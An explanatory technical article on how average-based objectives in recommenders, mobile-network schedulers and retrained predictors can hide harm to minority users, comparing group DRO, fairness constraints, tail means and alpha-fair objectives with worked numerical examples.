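# How average-based objectives can hide harm to minorities of users

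## What an average can hide, and three ways to change the objective

Recommender systems, mobile networks, pricing software and chatbots each serve many people with one set of rules. To compare two sets of rules, engineers usually pick a score for each user (minutes watched, data rate, a thumbs-up), average it over all users, and prefer the version with the higher average. This kind of target is a *mean objective*. The average can rise while a small share of users end up worse off. These *minority users* may share a language or a neighbourhood, or they may have nothing in common except that the system works differently for them.

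A hypothetical service has 100 users, and each gets 50 points of value from it. An update raises 96 of them to 52 points and drops the other four to 30. The 96 gain a total of 192 points and the other four lose a total of 80, so the mean rises from 50 to 51.12, and a team that judges updates by the mean ships this one. The mean would still have risen if the four had each lost any amount less than 48 points.

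### Why designers use means

To optimise an objective is to search for the settings of a system that make some chosen number as good as possible. In machine learning the settings are the model's parameters, often millions or billions of them, and the number is usually a loss, a measure of error where lower is better. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives the standard form:

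$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters and $f_i(w)$ for the loss on training example $i$. At each training step, the computer draws an example at random, uses the gradient to find a direction that lowers the loss on that example, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a step based on one random example goes in the right direction on average. The computation needed for each step doesn't grow with the size of the data set.

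Objectives based on the worst-off users lack this convenience. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that gradients estimated from small samples are biased for such objectives. Suppose the objective for the 100 users is the mean score of the worst five, which is 34.4 after the update. We estimate it by drawing ten users at random and taking their lowest score. About 65 per cent of draws contain none of the four low-scoring users, and in those draws the lowest score is 52. Over many draws, the estimate averages 44.3, about ten points too high. The mean score of each draw, by contrast, averages exactly 51.12, the mean for all 100 users. Levy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the draws get bigger, and they use this fact to build workable training methods.

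Means are also easy to estimate from an experiment. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares their metrics. Each user gets only one version, so nobody observes how the update affected any particular person. The test can still estimate the average effect because, as Kallus (2022) notes in *Treatment Effect Risk*, the average of everyone's individual change equals the difference between the two groups' averages.

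Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) at LinkedIn add in *Fairness through Experimentation* that an average is simple and scales up to a total. For example, a site with a million sessions today would have 1.05 million after the rollout. An average also gives each version a single number, so a team can rank the versions without arguing about whose score matters.

### Three ways a harm goes unnoticed

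In the example, the data include the harm, but the 192 gained points outweigh the 80 lost points in the sum. Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe the same problem with ten users who each visit a website once a day. One update doubles everyone's visits, while another more than quadruples some users' visits and cuts other users' visits. The total is the same, so a team whose test platform shows only averages can't tell the two updates apart. They also report that changes at LinkedIn with no detectable average effect often did affect some users. The company dropped one promotion of a feature because it increased inequality in how much members used the site, though it had done the rest of the site no harm on average.

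Harm of this outweighed kind is hard to pin down even for someone who goes looking. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, takes a test in which half the users click under the old version and half click under the new one. Perhaps the change affected no one. Perhaps it affected everyone, with half the users gaining and half losing. If each user's two responses were independent coin flips, the average effect would be zero and a quarter of the users would be worse off. The test data alone can only put bounds on the share who lose, and in this case the bounds run from nobody to half. (The 100-user example is kinder than life here. Everyone started at 50, so anyone who turns up at 30 must have lost.)

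Another failure occurs when the score doesn't measure the harm. Suppose the points measure approval, and the four users keep approving of, or clicking on, something that is bad for them. All 100 users then score 52, so the data show no low scores or gap between groups that would prompt an investigation. Fixing this requires a different score, because the remedies described below all work with the existing ones.

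The mean can also rise when badly served users leave. If the four quit, the mean over the remaining 96 is 52, which is higher than if they had stayed and been miserable. The worse the update is for them, the sooner they leave and stop lowering the mean. Retraining on the people who remain can then turn this into a feedback loop. Keeping the users who left in the count fixes much of the problem. If they are scored at zero, the mean over the original 100 is 49.92, slightly below where it started, so even a team that goes by the mean would hold the update back.

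### Three other objectives

The papers in this area mostly minimise losses. This section uses scores, where higher is better, so maximums and minimums swap in the formulas. Below, $s_i(\theta)$ is the score of user $i$ under parameters $\theta$.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the observed mix of users with the worst mix in some set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim Q}\,[s_i(\theta)]$$

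Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the set contain every mix within a fixed distance of the observed one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, allow any mix of labelled groups, a version called *group DRO*. The worst mix puts all its weight on the lowest-scoring group, so the objective reduces to that group's average, or *worst-group performance*.

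If the four users are labelled as a group, worst-group performance falls from 50 to 30 and the update fails. When a team guards against a set of possible user mixes, the result depends heavily on which mixes the set includes. A mix in which a share $p$ of users are like the four has a mean of $52 - 22p$, which stays above 50 until $p$ passes roughly 9 per cent. A team that guards only against a doubling of the minority, from 4 to 8 per cent, gets a worst-case mean of 50.24 and ships the update. Sagawa and colleagues warn that if the set is very broad, the model may end up trained for worst cases that will never occur.

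The labels matter just as much, because Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for the people who later use the model. Suppose the company's only labels are for two regions of 50 users, and two of the four users live in each. Both regions then average 51.12, and worst-group performance goes up. If all four live in one region of 20 people, that region drops to 47.6 and the update fails. A company can't label every subgroup, since the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially as traits combine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) raises this difficulty for evaluations of AI models generally.

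A *fairness constraint* keeps the mean and limits how far groups may differ. For two groups $A$ and $B$ with average scores $M_A$ and $M_B$:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M_A(\theta) - M_B(\theta)| \le \gamma$$

Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, state the same problem in terms of losses. In the example, the update widens the gap between the 96 and the four from 0 to 22, so any limit below 22 blocks it. If the group is instead the region of 20, the gap is only 4.4, and a limit of 5 allows the update even though the region is worse off.

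As the last case suggests, a limit on the gap between groups doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) works out how such a limit affects numerical predictions when the penalty is squared error. The best solution keeps the weighted average of the two groups the same and moves both groups towards it until the gap is within the limit. Applying this to the 100 users assumes that a designer can move points around freely, which designers mostly can't. With a limit of 5, the 96 users would get 51.32 points each and the other four 46.32, and the mean would still be 51.12. The update would then satisfy the constraint, but the four would still be worse off than before it. Getting them back to 50 would require a limit of about 1.17.

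A limit on the gap can also reject an update that helps everyone. An update that raised the 96 users to 60 points and the other four to 51 would break a limit of 5. A designer can also meet any limit by making the better-served group worse off (*levelling down*). One way to avoid both problems is to replace the gap limit with a minimum for each group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, do this with errors, minimising the overall error while keeping every group's error under a ceiling. With a minimum of 50 points for each group, the original update fails and the 60-and-51 update passes.

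The floor is also easier to compute. If each group's loss is *convex* in the parameters (bowl-shaped, so that going downhill leads to the lowest point), then putting a ceiling on each loss keeps the problem convex. The gap version limits the difference between two losses, which may not be convex even when both losses are, so Khalili and colleagues had to devise an algorithm that solves a series of convex problems instead.

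*Tail metrics* do without labels. Sort the users from lowest score to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and let $k$ be the number of people in the bottom $q$ per cent. The percentile and the *tail mean* are then

$$P_q = s_{(k)}, \qquad T_q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$$

The update raises the 5th percentile, which is the score of the fifth-lowest user, from 50 to 52, but it lowers the mean of the worst five from 50 to 34.4. The two measures lead to opposite decisions even though they concern the same five people. Because the percentile is one person's score, it would still be 52 if the other four had dropped to zero. The 4th percentile, only one user lower, is 30.

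Finance has long used the tail mean, under the name *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), for the same reason. According to *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, it measures the dangers beyond the percentile. The tail mean is also better to train on than the percentile. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021), which trains one model across many users' devices, notes that the tail mean is a continuous and convex function of the losses, whereas a percentile can jump.

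The tail mean is a form of DRO. Levy and colleagues write it as the worst mix in which no example's weight exceeds a cap. For the worst 5 per cent of 100 users the cap is one fifth, whereas the ordinary mean gives everyone one hundredth. The worst mix puts a fifth on each of the four worst-off users and the remaining fifth on one user at 52, which gives 34.4 again. So no group of five or more users, labelled or not, can average less than 34.4. *Just Train Twice* (2021) makes the corresponding point about losses, provided the chosen fraction is close to the size of the smallest group. A much larger fraction hides the harm. The mean of the worst 20 is 47.6, the mean of the worst 44 is exactly 50, and the mean of the worst 50 has gone up.

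| What the team looks at | Before | After | Ship the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 51.12 | Yes |
| Worst group, with the four labelled | 50 | 30 | No |
| Worst group, two regions of 50 with two of the four in each | 50 | 51.12 | Yes |
| Gap between the four and the rest, limit of 5 | 0 | 22 | No |
| Gap between a region of 20 and the rest, limit of 5 | 0 | 4.4 | Yes |
| 5th percentile | 50 | 52 | Yes |
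| Mean of the worst five | 50 | 34.4 | No |
| Mean of the worst 50 | 50 | 50.24 | Yes |

Anyone who chooses a remedy still has to decide how small a group can be and still count, which labels to collect, and whether to compare people with each other or with their own past.

Tail metrics can miss users who end up worse off than they were before, because these metrics compare positions in a ranking, and different people can occupy the same position. Suppose four users scored 30 and the rest scored 52, and an update raised those four to 52 while dropping four others to 30. The mean, the percentile and the tail mean would not change, but four people would have lost 22 points each. Kallus therefore studies the tail mean of the individual *changes*, such as the average effect on the worst-affected 10 per cent. Nobody observes individual changes, so an A/B test gives only bounds on this tail mean,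 and those bounds depend on how well users' recorded traits predict who gains and who loses.

### Training on a number and only measuring it

A team can use any of these numbers in training, to guide every adjustment to the parameters, or only before release, to check finished versions of the model or choose between them. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* describes the usual practice of splitting the data into a training set for fitting the candidates, a validation set for choosing one of them, and a test set for estimating how well the chosen one performs. Measuring a tail mean on the test set doesn't change the model. Measuring it on the validation set lets the team choose the candidate with the best tail mean, but only from candidates that were trained on the ordinary mean.

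For the 100 users, a release check on the five worst-off users blocks the update, so everybody stays at 50, including the 96 who would have gained. Training on the tail mean might instead find a version that the check can't produce, with the 96 at 51 and the other four at 50, if one exists. Such training usually lowers average performance somewhat. Duchi and Namkoong describe this tradeoff, with better results on hard cases and a moderate loss in the mean.

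LinkedIn's method measures inequality rather than changing the objective. For every experiment, Saint-Jacques and colleagues compute the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality from economics that is zero when all users score the same. A parameter sets how much weight the analyst gives to inequality. Each month a team picks out the experiments that moved the index most and meets the people who ran them. With the parameter at 2, the 100-user update raises the index from 0 to about 0.012, which LinkedIn interprets to mean that avoiding the added inequality is worth giving up 1.2 per cent of the total. The update also raises the mean by 2.24 per cent, so it is still a net improvement at this setting, but not with the parameter at 4.

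Recent work on language models also measures tails. *SHARP* (2026) scores the social harm in models' answers and averages it over the worst 5 per cent of prompts. Models with similar average risk differ sharply on this measure. But the tail consists of prompts, so a person who gets slightly bad answers to everything might never appear in it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that public leaderboards rarely break scores down by subgroup.

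Tails are also hard to measure reliably. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the shape of the tail (how heavy it is, not how large) adds anything to the mean and an ordinary tail figure for telling models apart by toxicity. Using a protocol fixed in advance, Zhou identified three kinds of false positive and rejected the main claim under both scoring methods. That criticism doesn't apply to the tail mean, which is a simpler quantity, but the tail mean is still based on few people. For scores by group, Diana and colleagues show that the reliability of the worst group's figure depends mainly on the sample size of the smallest group, so a company with only four users from that group in its test has very little data to judge by.

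## Mobile networks: total data rate and users at the edge of a cell

A mobile network divides an area into cells, each with its own base station. Software in the station, called the *scheduler*, selects which phones receive data thousands of times a second. The obvious average-based objective is the total data rate, or *sum-rate*, because for a fixed number of users the highest total is also the highest average. A scheduler that maximises it may give nothing to a *cell-edge user*, whose phone is far from the station. The network records every user's rate, including any zeros, but serving those users would lower the total.

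### Why a distant phone is expensive

A weak signal carries fewer bits per second. If a nearby phone's link runs at 10 Mbit/s and a distant phone's at 1 Mbit/s, a one-megabit photo takes a tenth of a second to reach the nearby phone and one second to reach the distant one. In that second, the base station could have sent ten megabits to the nearby phone.

The distant phone also causes trouble next door. Neighbouring stations often share frequencies, so a signal meant for one phone is noise to another. The usual formula for the best rate a link can support, in bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, is

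$$r = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{interference} + \text{noise}}\right)$$

In a simple example, two neighbouring cells have one phone each, and the noise is 1. Phone A is close to its station and receives a signal of 1,008. Phone B is at the edge of its cell and receives a signal of 32, with interference of 31 from A's station, so its rate is 1. B's station causes interference of 15 at phone A, which cuts A's rate from about 10 to 6. Running B's station therefore gives B one bit but takes about four from A, and the total is 7 with both stations on, compared with about 10 with B's station off. Switching off B's station maximises the total but leaves B with no data.

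In *Percentile Optimization in Wireless Networks*, Khan and Adve (2024) note that maximizing the sum-rate, the total data rate across all users, assigns little or no power to users at the edge of a cell. In their simulations of a 70-user network, power settings chosen to maximize this total left the seven worst-off users with almost no data rate at every power limit they tried.

### Two users, one channel

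Suppose the 10 Mbit/s phone and the 1 Mbit/s phone take turns in the same cell. If the near phone gets a share $x$ of the time, their rates are $10x$ and $1-x$ Mbit/s.

The total rate is $1 + 9x$ Mbit/s, where $x$ is the near phone's share of the time. It is highest at $x = 1$, when the near phone gets 10 Mbit/s and the far one gets 0. *Proportional fairness* maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates, which splits the time equally and gives the phones 5 and 0.5 Mbit/s. *Max-min fairness* maximises the lowest rate. It gives the far phone ten elevenths of the time, and both phones get about 0.91 Mbit/s.

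All three belong to one family, the *alpha-fair* objectives. Ghadimi, Calabrese and colleagues (2016), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Power Control and Rate Adaptation*, give a general form, which for data rates $r_i$ and weights $w_i$ is

$$U_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i w_i\left(r_i^{\,1-\alpha} - 1\right)$$

With equal weights, $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum-rate. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, each term becomes a logarithm, which gives proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the objective approaches maximizing the lowest rate. For the two phones, the best ratio of the far phone's time to the near phone's is $10^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$.

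| α | Far phone's share of time | Near phone (Mbit/s) | Far phone (Mbit/s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum sum) | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 9.18 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 (harmonic mean) | 76% | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited (max-min) | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

The objective in the row for $\alpha = 2$ minimises the average download time across users. A file of fixed size takes a time proportional to $1/r$ to download, and maximising the harmonic mean of the rates minimises the average of $1/r$. Proportional fairness also uses an average over users, in this case of log-rates. Averaging starves the far phone because of the score being averaged, when that score counts the tenth megabit as much as the first.

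A scheduler can pursue proportional fairness with a simple rule. In each time slot, it divides the rate each phone could get now by the average rate that phone has been getting, and serves the phone with the highest ratio. The logarithm's slope at an average rate $R$ is $1/R$, so this ratio measures how much serving the phone would add to the sum of logs. A phone's average rate falls while it waits, so its ratio rises and it eventually gets served.

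### Average welfare, the worst-off and the Nash product

The choice of $\alpha$ involves an old dispute in moral philosophy. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Harsanyi argued that people should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and that a rational person would then choose the rules with the highest average welfare. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people would have no basis for assigning such chances. With so much at stake and no second try, he thought they would choose rules that protect whoever ends up in the worst position.

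Max-min roughly matches Rawls's view, but maximizing the sum-rate doesn't match Harsanyi's, because he averaged welfare, which doesn't rise in proportion to data rate. Going from no connection to half a megabit per second lets someone send messages and call for help, while going from 5 to 10 mostly makes videos sharper. If every doubling of the rate adds the same amount of welfare, maximizing average welfare gives proportional fairness. If extra speed loses its value faster than that, $\alpha$ is above 1. A follower of Harsanyi can therefore defend almost any row of the table, depending on how much people benefit from faster data.

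Harsanyi objected that protecting the worst-off demands enormous sacrifices for trivial gains, and radio supplies examples. If the far phone's link drops from 1 Mbit/s to 0.1, max-min gives it 99 per cent of the airtime, and both phones end up at about 0.1. Khan and Adve cite a result that in large networks the lowest achievable rate approaches zero as users are added, so one very poor link can leave everyone with a very low rate. Rawls's partial answer was that he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small allocations. Deciding whether a village gets usable service is arguably closer to a question about basic institutions than filling a half-millisecond scheduling slot is.

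The Nash product comes from bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that the only outcome meeting a few conditions for a fair bargain is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. If no deal means no data, each user's gain is their data rate. Maximising the product of the rates is the same as maximising the sum of their logs, so proportional fairness, which maximises that sum, is Nash's solution applied to data rates.

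One of Nash's conditions is that changing the units of one party's gains must not change the outcome. This is why the two phones split the time equally however bad the far link is. If the far link ran at 0.1 Mbit/s, the far phone would still get half the time, and so an average of 0.05 Mbit/s. That may satisfy someone who thinks people are owed equal access to the channel, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks they are owed a working connection.

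### Percentile targets

Standards bodies mostly set targets for the 5th-percentile rate, which about 95 per cent of users reach or exceed, instead of choosing an $\alpha$. Khan and Adve report that 3GPP, the organisation that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, calls for a threefold improvement in this rate, and that an equipment maker has proposed a target of 5 Gbit/s for 6G. They also cite the 2017 minimum requirements for 5G from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, among the documents that treat low-percentile rates as crucial. Academic papers more often use the 10th percentile.

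A percentile is appealing because it is measured in megabits per second. Khan and Adve relay the objection that a score such as $U_\alpha$ has no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether a given change in it is worthwhile.

The operators' alliance NGMN (Next Generation Mobile Networks) has a rule that covers the whole distribution of users' data rates. *SCAR* (Comṣa, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as follows. Each user's rate is divided by the average, a curve shows the share of users below each level, and that curve must stay to the right of a fixed sloping line. If the two percentages were equal along the line, for instance, at most 10 per cent of users could have less than 10 per cent of the average rate. Because the rule only compares users with the average, a network that is equally slow for everyone passes.

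Proportional fairness is an unreliable stand-in for low-percentile rates, although it was meant to protect edge users and many engineers use it this way. Khan and Adve cite one of their own earlier algorithms, which beat a standard method on the sum of logs but produced a lower 10th-percentile rate. The same thing happens if ten users have different rates and the slowest user's rate halves while the fastest user's triples. The product of the rates rises by half, so the sum of logs goes up, but the 10th percentile, which for ten users is the lowest rate, halves.

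A 5th-percentile target is fairly safe to report after the fact but dangerous to optimise, because the best solution cuts off everyone below that percentile. With 100 users, the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest data rate, so giving power to the lowest four does nothing to raise it. Khan and Adve prove this result for users who share a power budget without interfering with each other. They add that the same holds with interference, since transmitting to the lowest four would also disturb the fifth.

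Their alternative is to maximise the sum of the lowest $q$ per cent of rates, which is the tail mean multiplied by the number of users in the tail. This objective is the sum-rate when $q = 100$ and max-min when the tail contains only one user. They illustrate this range of objectives with six users on separate channels, two of which are very noisy. Some of the figures below are calculated from the percentages they give.

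| What the scheduler maximises | Two users with noisy channels | Other four users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all six rates | zero and near zero | unequal, two of them very high | 24.4 |
| Sum of the lowest three | 0.66 and 0.91 | 3.94 each | 17.3 |
| Lowest rate | 1.15 each | 1.15 each | 6.9 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers the total data rate by 29 per cent and connects both weak users. Moving from the second to the third raises their rates by 0.49 and 0.24 but lowers the rate of each of the other four users by 2.79, the kind of trade Harsanyi objected to. Khan and Adve say there is no inherently best $q$ and leave the choice to the operator.

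In this example the channels don't interfere and the problem is convex, so ordinary software finds the best answer. Interference makes the problem harder, because raising one phone's power lowers its neighbours' rates. Khan and Adve prove that choosing the power levels is then *strongly NP-hard* whenever the tail contains more than one user, which means that no known algorithm is both fast and exact on every large network. They show that a fast method would also solve the maximum independent set problem, a famously hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. Max-min power control still has an efficient exact solution, but in the second part of the work, Khan and Adve note that even max-min becomes hard once stations steer their signals with several antennas.

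The paper uses methods that improve the answer step by step until no small change helps, so they may miss the best answer. In the simulated 70-user network, averaged over 1,000 random layouts, the sum of the lowest seven rates was almost double the sum under proportional fairness at a typical power level. The paper plots only the lowest rates, so it is unclear how much the other 63 users lost. Speed is also a problem, because a 21-user case took 13 seconds on a desktop computer and a 5G scheduler often has about half a millisecond. A purpose-built solver would be faster, but to meet that limit it would have to cut the time by a factor of about 26,000.

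### Rewards for learned controllers

Because exact solutions are infeasible, many researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The designer then has to build their view of fairness into the reward.

Ghadimi and colleagues at Huawei did this in 2016 with the harmonic mean. They simulated three cells carrying 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the load, with a controller in each that adjusted the cell's power in small steps. When every user always had data waiting, the 5th-percentile rate was 63 per cent higher and the median 15 per cent higher than with stations fixed at full power, while total throughput was less than 10 per cent lower. The controllers had lowered the power in the quiet cells, which slowed users there somewhat but reduced interference in the busy cell.

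With bursty traffic, where users download a small file and then pause, the 5th percentile rose by 94 per cent and the total didn't fall. However, the comparison was with fixed full power, which doesn't give the highest total the network could reach, so fairness may reduce the total by more than these figures suggest. The controllers also kept training in the layouts used to test them.

Naderializadeh, Sydir and colleagues (2020), in *Resource Management in Wireless Networks via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a dial into the reward:

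$$\text{reward} = \sum_{i\ \text{served}} \left(\frac{1}{\bar r_i}\right)^{\lambda} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the user's current rate and $\bar r_i$ the long-run average. The formula gives the sum-rate at $\lambda = 0$ and roughly the proportional-fairness ratio at $\lambda = 1$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.8. They chose among the trained models using a different measure, the mean rate plus three times the 5th-percentile rate, because they reasoned that edge performance is typically three times harder to improve. In simulations with four stations and 24 users, the controllers first increased the sum-rate to the detriment of the 5th-percentile rate, then gradually gave up some of the sum-rate to improve the 5th-percentile rate.

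Later papers also trained on a reward that differed from the score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization with Mixture Datasets* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a 5th-percentile rate describes a whole episode and all its users, so it can't be broken into a reward for each step. *An Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Radio Resource Management* (Eldeeb and Alves, 2025) also scores its controllers on the total rate and the 5th-percentile rate but trains them on the weighted reward.

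Using the weighted reward instead of the 5th-percentile rate may be better for the worst-served user. Under Eldeeb and Alves's definition, the 5th-percentile rate of their 20 users is the second-lowest rate, so the worst-served user could receive no data without lowering the score. The weighted reward does take account of that user, whose weight grows the longer they wait.

The reward alone doesn't determine the balance, though. Eldeeb and Alves trained two algorithms on the same reward, and one of them, DQN, reached a higher total but a noticeably lower 5th percentile than the other. Naderializadeh and colleagues found instead that DQN did better for edge users. An operator who only sets $\lambda$ therefore doesn't know what trade-off will result.

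Comṣa and colleagues trained simulated controllers to satisfy the NGMN rule. They classed each moment as unfair, feasible or "overfair", which means giving up speed for more equality than the rule requires. Averaged over ten learning algorithms, controllers spent 56 per cent of the time in the feasible zone, and 88 per cent once they received compressed summaries of signal quality. But the check covers only users between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the distribution. It leaves out the bottom 30 per cent, so it is poorly suited to protecting users at the edge of a cell.

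The clearest comparison of rewards comes from Wi-Fi. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, simulated three access points 20 metres apart, each with two devices. The middle one suffers the most interference. They trained the same system with three rewards:

| Reward | Total throughput | Middle access point |
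|---|---|---|
| Number of successful transmissions | about 1.8 | starved |
| Logarithmic bonus for access points with low past throughput | about 1.6 | starved |
| The same bonus, plus a penalty for collisions | about 1.5 | slightly below the other two |

(Throughput here is the share of time slots with a successful transmission, added up over the access points.)

The logarithmic bonus resembles proportional fairness but failed to protect the middle access point. An access point with past throughput $u$ earns $\log(1/u)$ for each success, so over time it contributes about $u\log(1/u)$, which is zero at $u = 0$. Under the sum of logs, an access point with no throughput would contribute minus infinity, and no gain elsewhere could make up for it. With the bonus, the outer two could keep collecting positive rewards while the middle one stayed silent. The added penalty lowers every access point's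 reward for collisions in proportion to its transmit power, which holds back the outer two. This let the middle one transmit, but total throughput was about 17 per cent lower than with the first reward.

### Five devices on a real 5G network

The results described so far all come from calculations or simulations. *ALLSTaR* (Elkael, Polese and colleagues, 2025) tested schedulers over the air, on a private 5G network with five devices. Three had good signals, and the other two were in a corridor, separated from the base station's radio by a thick-walled room. In one test, the researchers sent each device 24 Mbit/s, more in total than the channel could carry. In another, they sent bursts of traffic. They ran each test ten times, for seven minutes a run, and counted a device as starved if it failed to connect or went more than 30 seconds without data.

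The scheduler that always picks the best channel starved at least one device in every run of both tests, which reproduces the two-phone example on real equipment. It was the only one of the nine schedulers in that group to do so. Another, which blends proportional fairness with a preference for good channels, starved a device in 70 per cent of the steady-traffic runs and all of the bursty ones.

A scheduler designed to favour edge users did something stranger. It first allocates the channel by proportional fairness, then sometimes lets edge users take over part of it. The average rates, in Mbit/s, were:

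| Scheduler | Two devices in the corridor | Three devices with good signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 13.25 and 14.00 | 19.84, 15.27 and 16.68 | 79.0 |
| "Edge user friendly" | 11.07 and 15.67 | 21.85, 22.45 and 22.27 | 93.3 |

The total is 18 per cent higher with the edge-friendly scheduler, and four of the five devices are better off. The slowest device, the kind the scheduler was meant to help, is worse off. Elkael and colleagues suspect the cause is that the scheduler identifies edge users by their low recent throughput. A device with a good signal can therefore count as an edge user after a slow spell. It then takes extra airtime, which lowers the other devices' averages until they count as edge users too. They suggest using signal quality instead. A language model wrote the code for this scheduler from the original paper, and the researchers found no discrepancies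 when they reviewed it.

In the bursty test, proportional fairness had some of the worst delays, and a significant portion of its packets took up to a second to arrive. A device with a poor signal has to wait for its average rate to fall far enough before it gets a slot. Its average rate over several minutes can look respectable even if the delays would make a video call unusable.

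## A text predictor retrained on the users who stay

People who give up on a piece of software usually disappear from its data, whereas a phone that gets no data still shows up in the network's statistics. Retraining the software on the remaining users can then drive away more people like those who left. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this feedback loop *disparity amplification*. Its opening example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents.

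### How a small imbalance grows

In their model, a company retrains in rounds. Each time, it picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over its current users (this section uses losses, so lower is better). Group $k$ has $N_k$ users with an average loss of $R_k$, and its size in the next round is

$$N_k^{(t+1)} = N_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\right) + b_k$$

The retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises. The number of newcomers, $b_k$, is the same every round, regardless of how good the software is.

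Suppose all $K$ groups have the same size and the same loss $R$, and their numbers would repeat exactly from round to round. Chance will still make one group slightly bigger. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the imbalance then grows if

$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{1-\nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/K}$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists the slope of each group's loss at the current parameters, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The left side measures how far the groups' losses move apart when the mix of users shifts. The right side is the share of users who leave each round, divided by how sharply retention responds to loss and multiplied by the number of groups.

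In the paper's simplest example, half the users want the number −1, half want +1, and the software has to give everyone the same number $\theta$. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the number they want. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where every user's loss is 1. If the share of users who stay each round is $\nu = e^{-\text{loss}}$, about 37 per cent stay.

At $\theta = 0$ the slopes of the two losses are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the matrix has entries of 2 and −2 and its largest eigenvalue is 4. This exceeds the threshold of $2(e-1)$, or about 3.4, so the even split is unstable, and each round multiplies a small imbalance by about 1.10.

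The table follows the equations from a start slightly off balance, with 1,000 newcomers to each group per round. (A perfectly even split would have about 1,582 users in each.)

| Round | Smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,424 | 1,740 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1,287 | 2,158 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1,118 | 3,678 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
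| 30 | 1,049 | 7,882 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The average loss more than halves and the total number of users nearly triples, so a company that tracked only those two figures would see only improvement. Keeping $\theta$ at 0 would be fairer but would leave the company with about 3,200 users instead of 8,900. Eventually $\theta$ approaches +1 and the software serves only the larger group. The smaller group never quite disappears, because newcomers keep trying the product, but fewer than 2 per cent of its members stay for another round.

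The loop isn't inevitable, even in this example. If retention were $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$, the threshold would be about 6.4 and the even split would be stable. Having less patient users helps keep the split stable because so many leave each round that newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups, make up most of the next training set. If the loss were absolute distance instead of squared distance, the best $\theta$ would be the median, which jumps to whichever group is bigger, and no retention function could make the even split stable.

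### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst nearby mix of users (DRO), with distance measured by the chi-squared divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of user $i$ in the observed mix $P$, and $q_i$ is that user's weight in the alternative mix $Q$. Doubling the weight of one tenth of the users, and lowering everyone else's to compensate, gives a distance of about 0.11. Putting all the weight on that tenth gives a distance of 9.

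The company then decides how small a group it wants to protect. If the smallest such group makes up a share $\alpha_{\min}$ of users, it allows every mix within a distance of

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2$$

For a group that makes up a tenth of users, this radius is 81, which is large enough to include the mix made up of that group alone, whichever tenth it is. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the average loss of any group of that size or larger. Reducing the worst-case loss limits the average loss of all these groups, so the company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, as it would with group DRO, but it does have to guess $\alpha_{\min}$.

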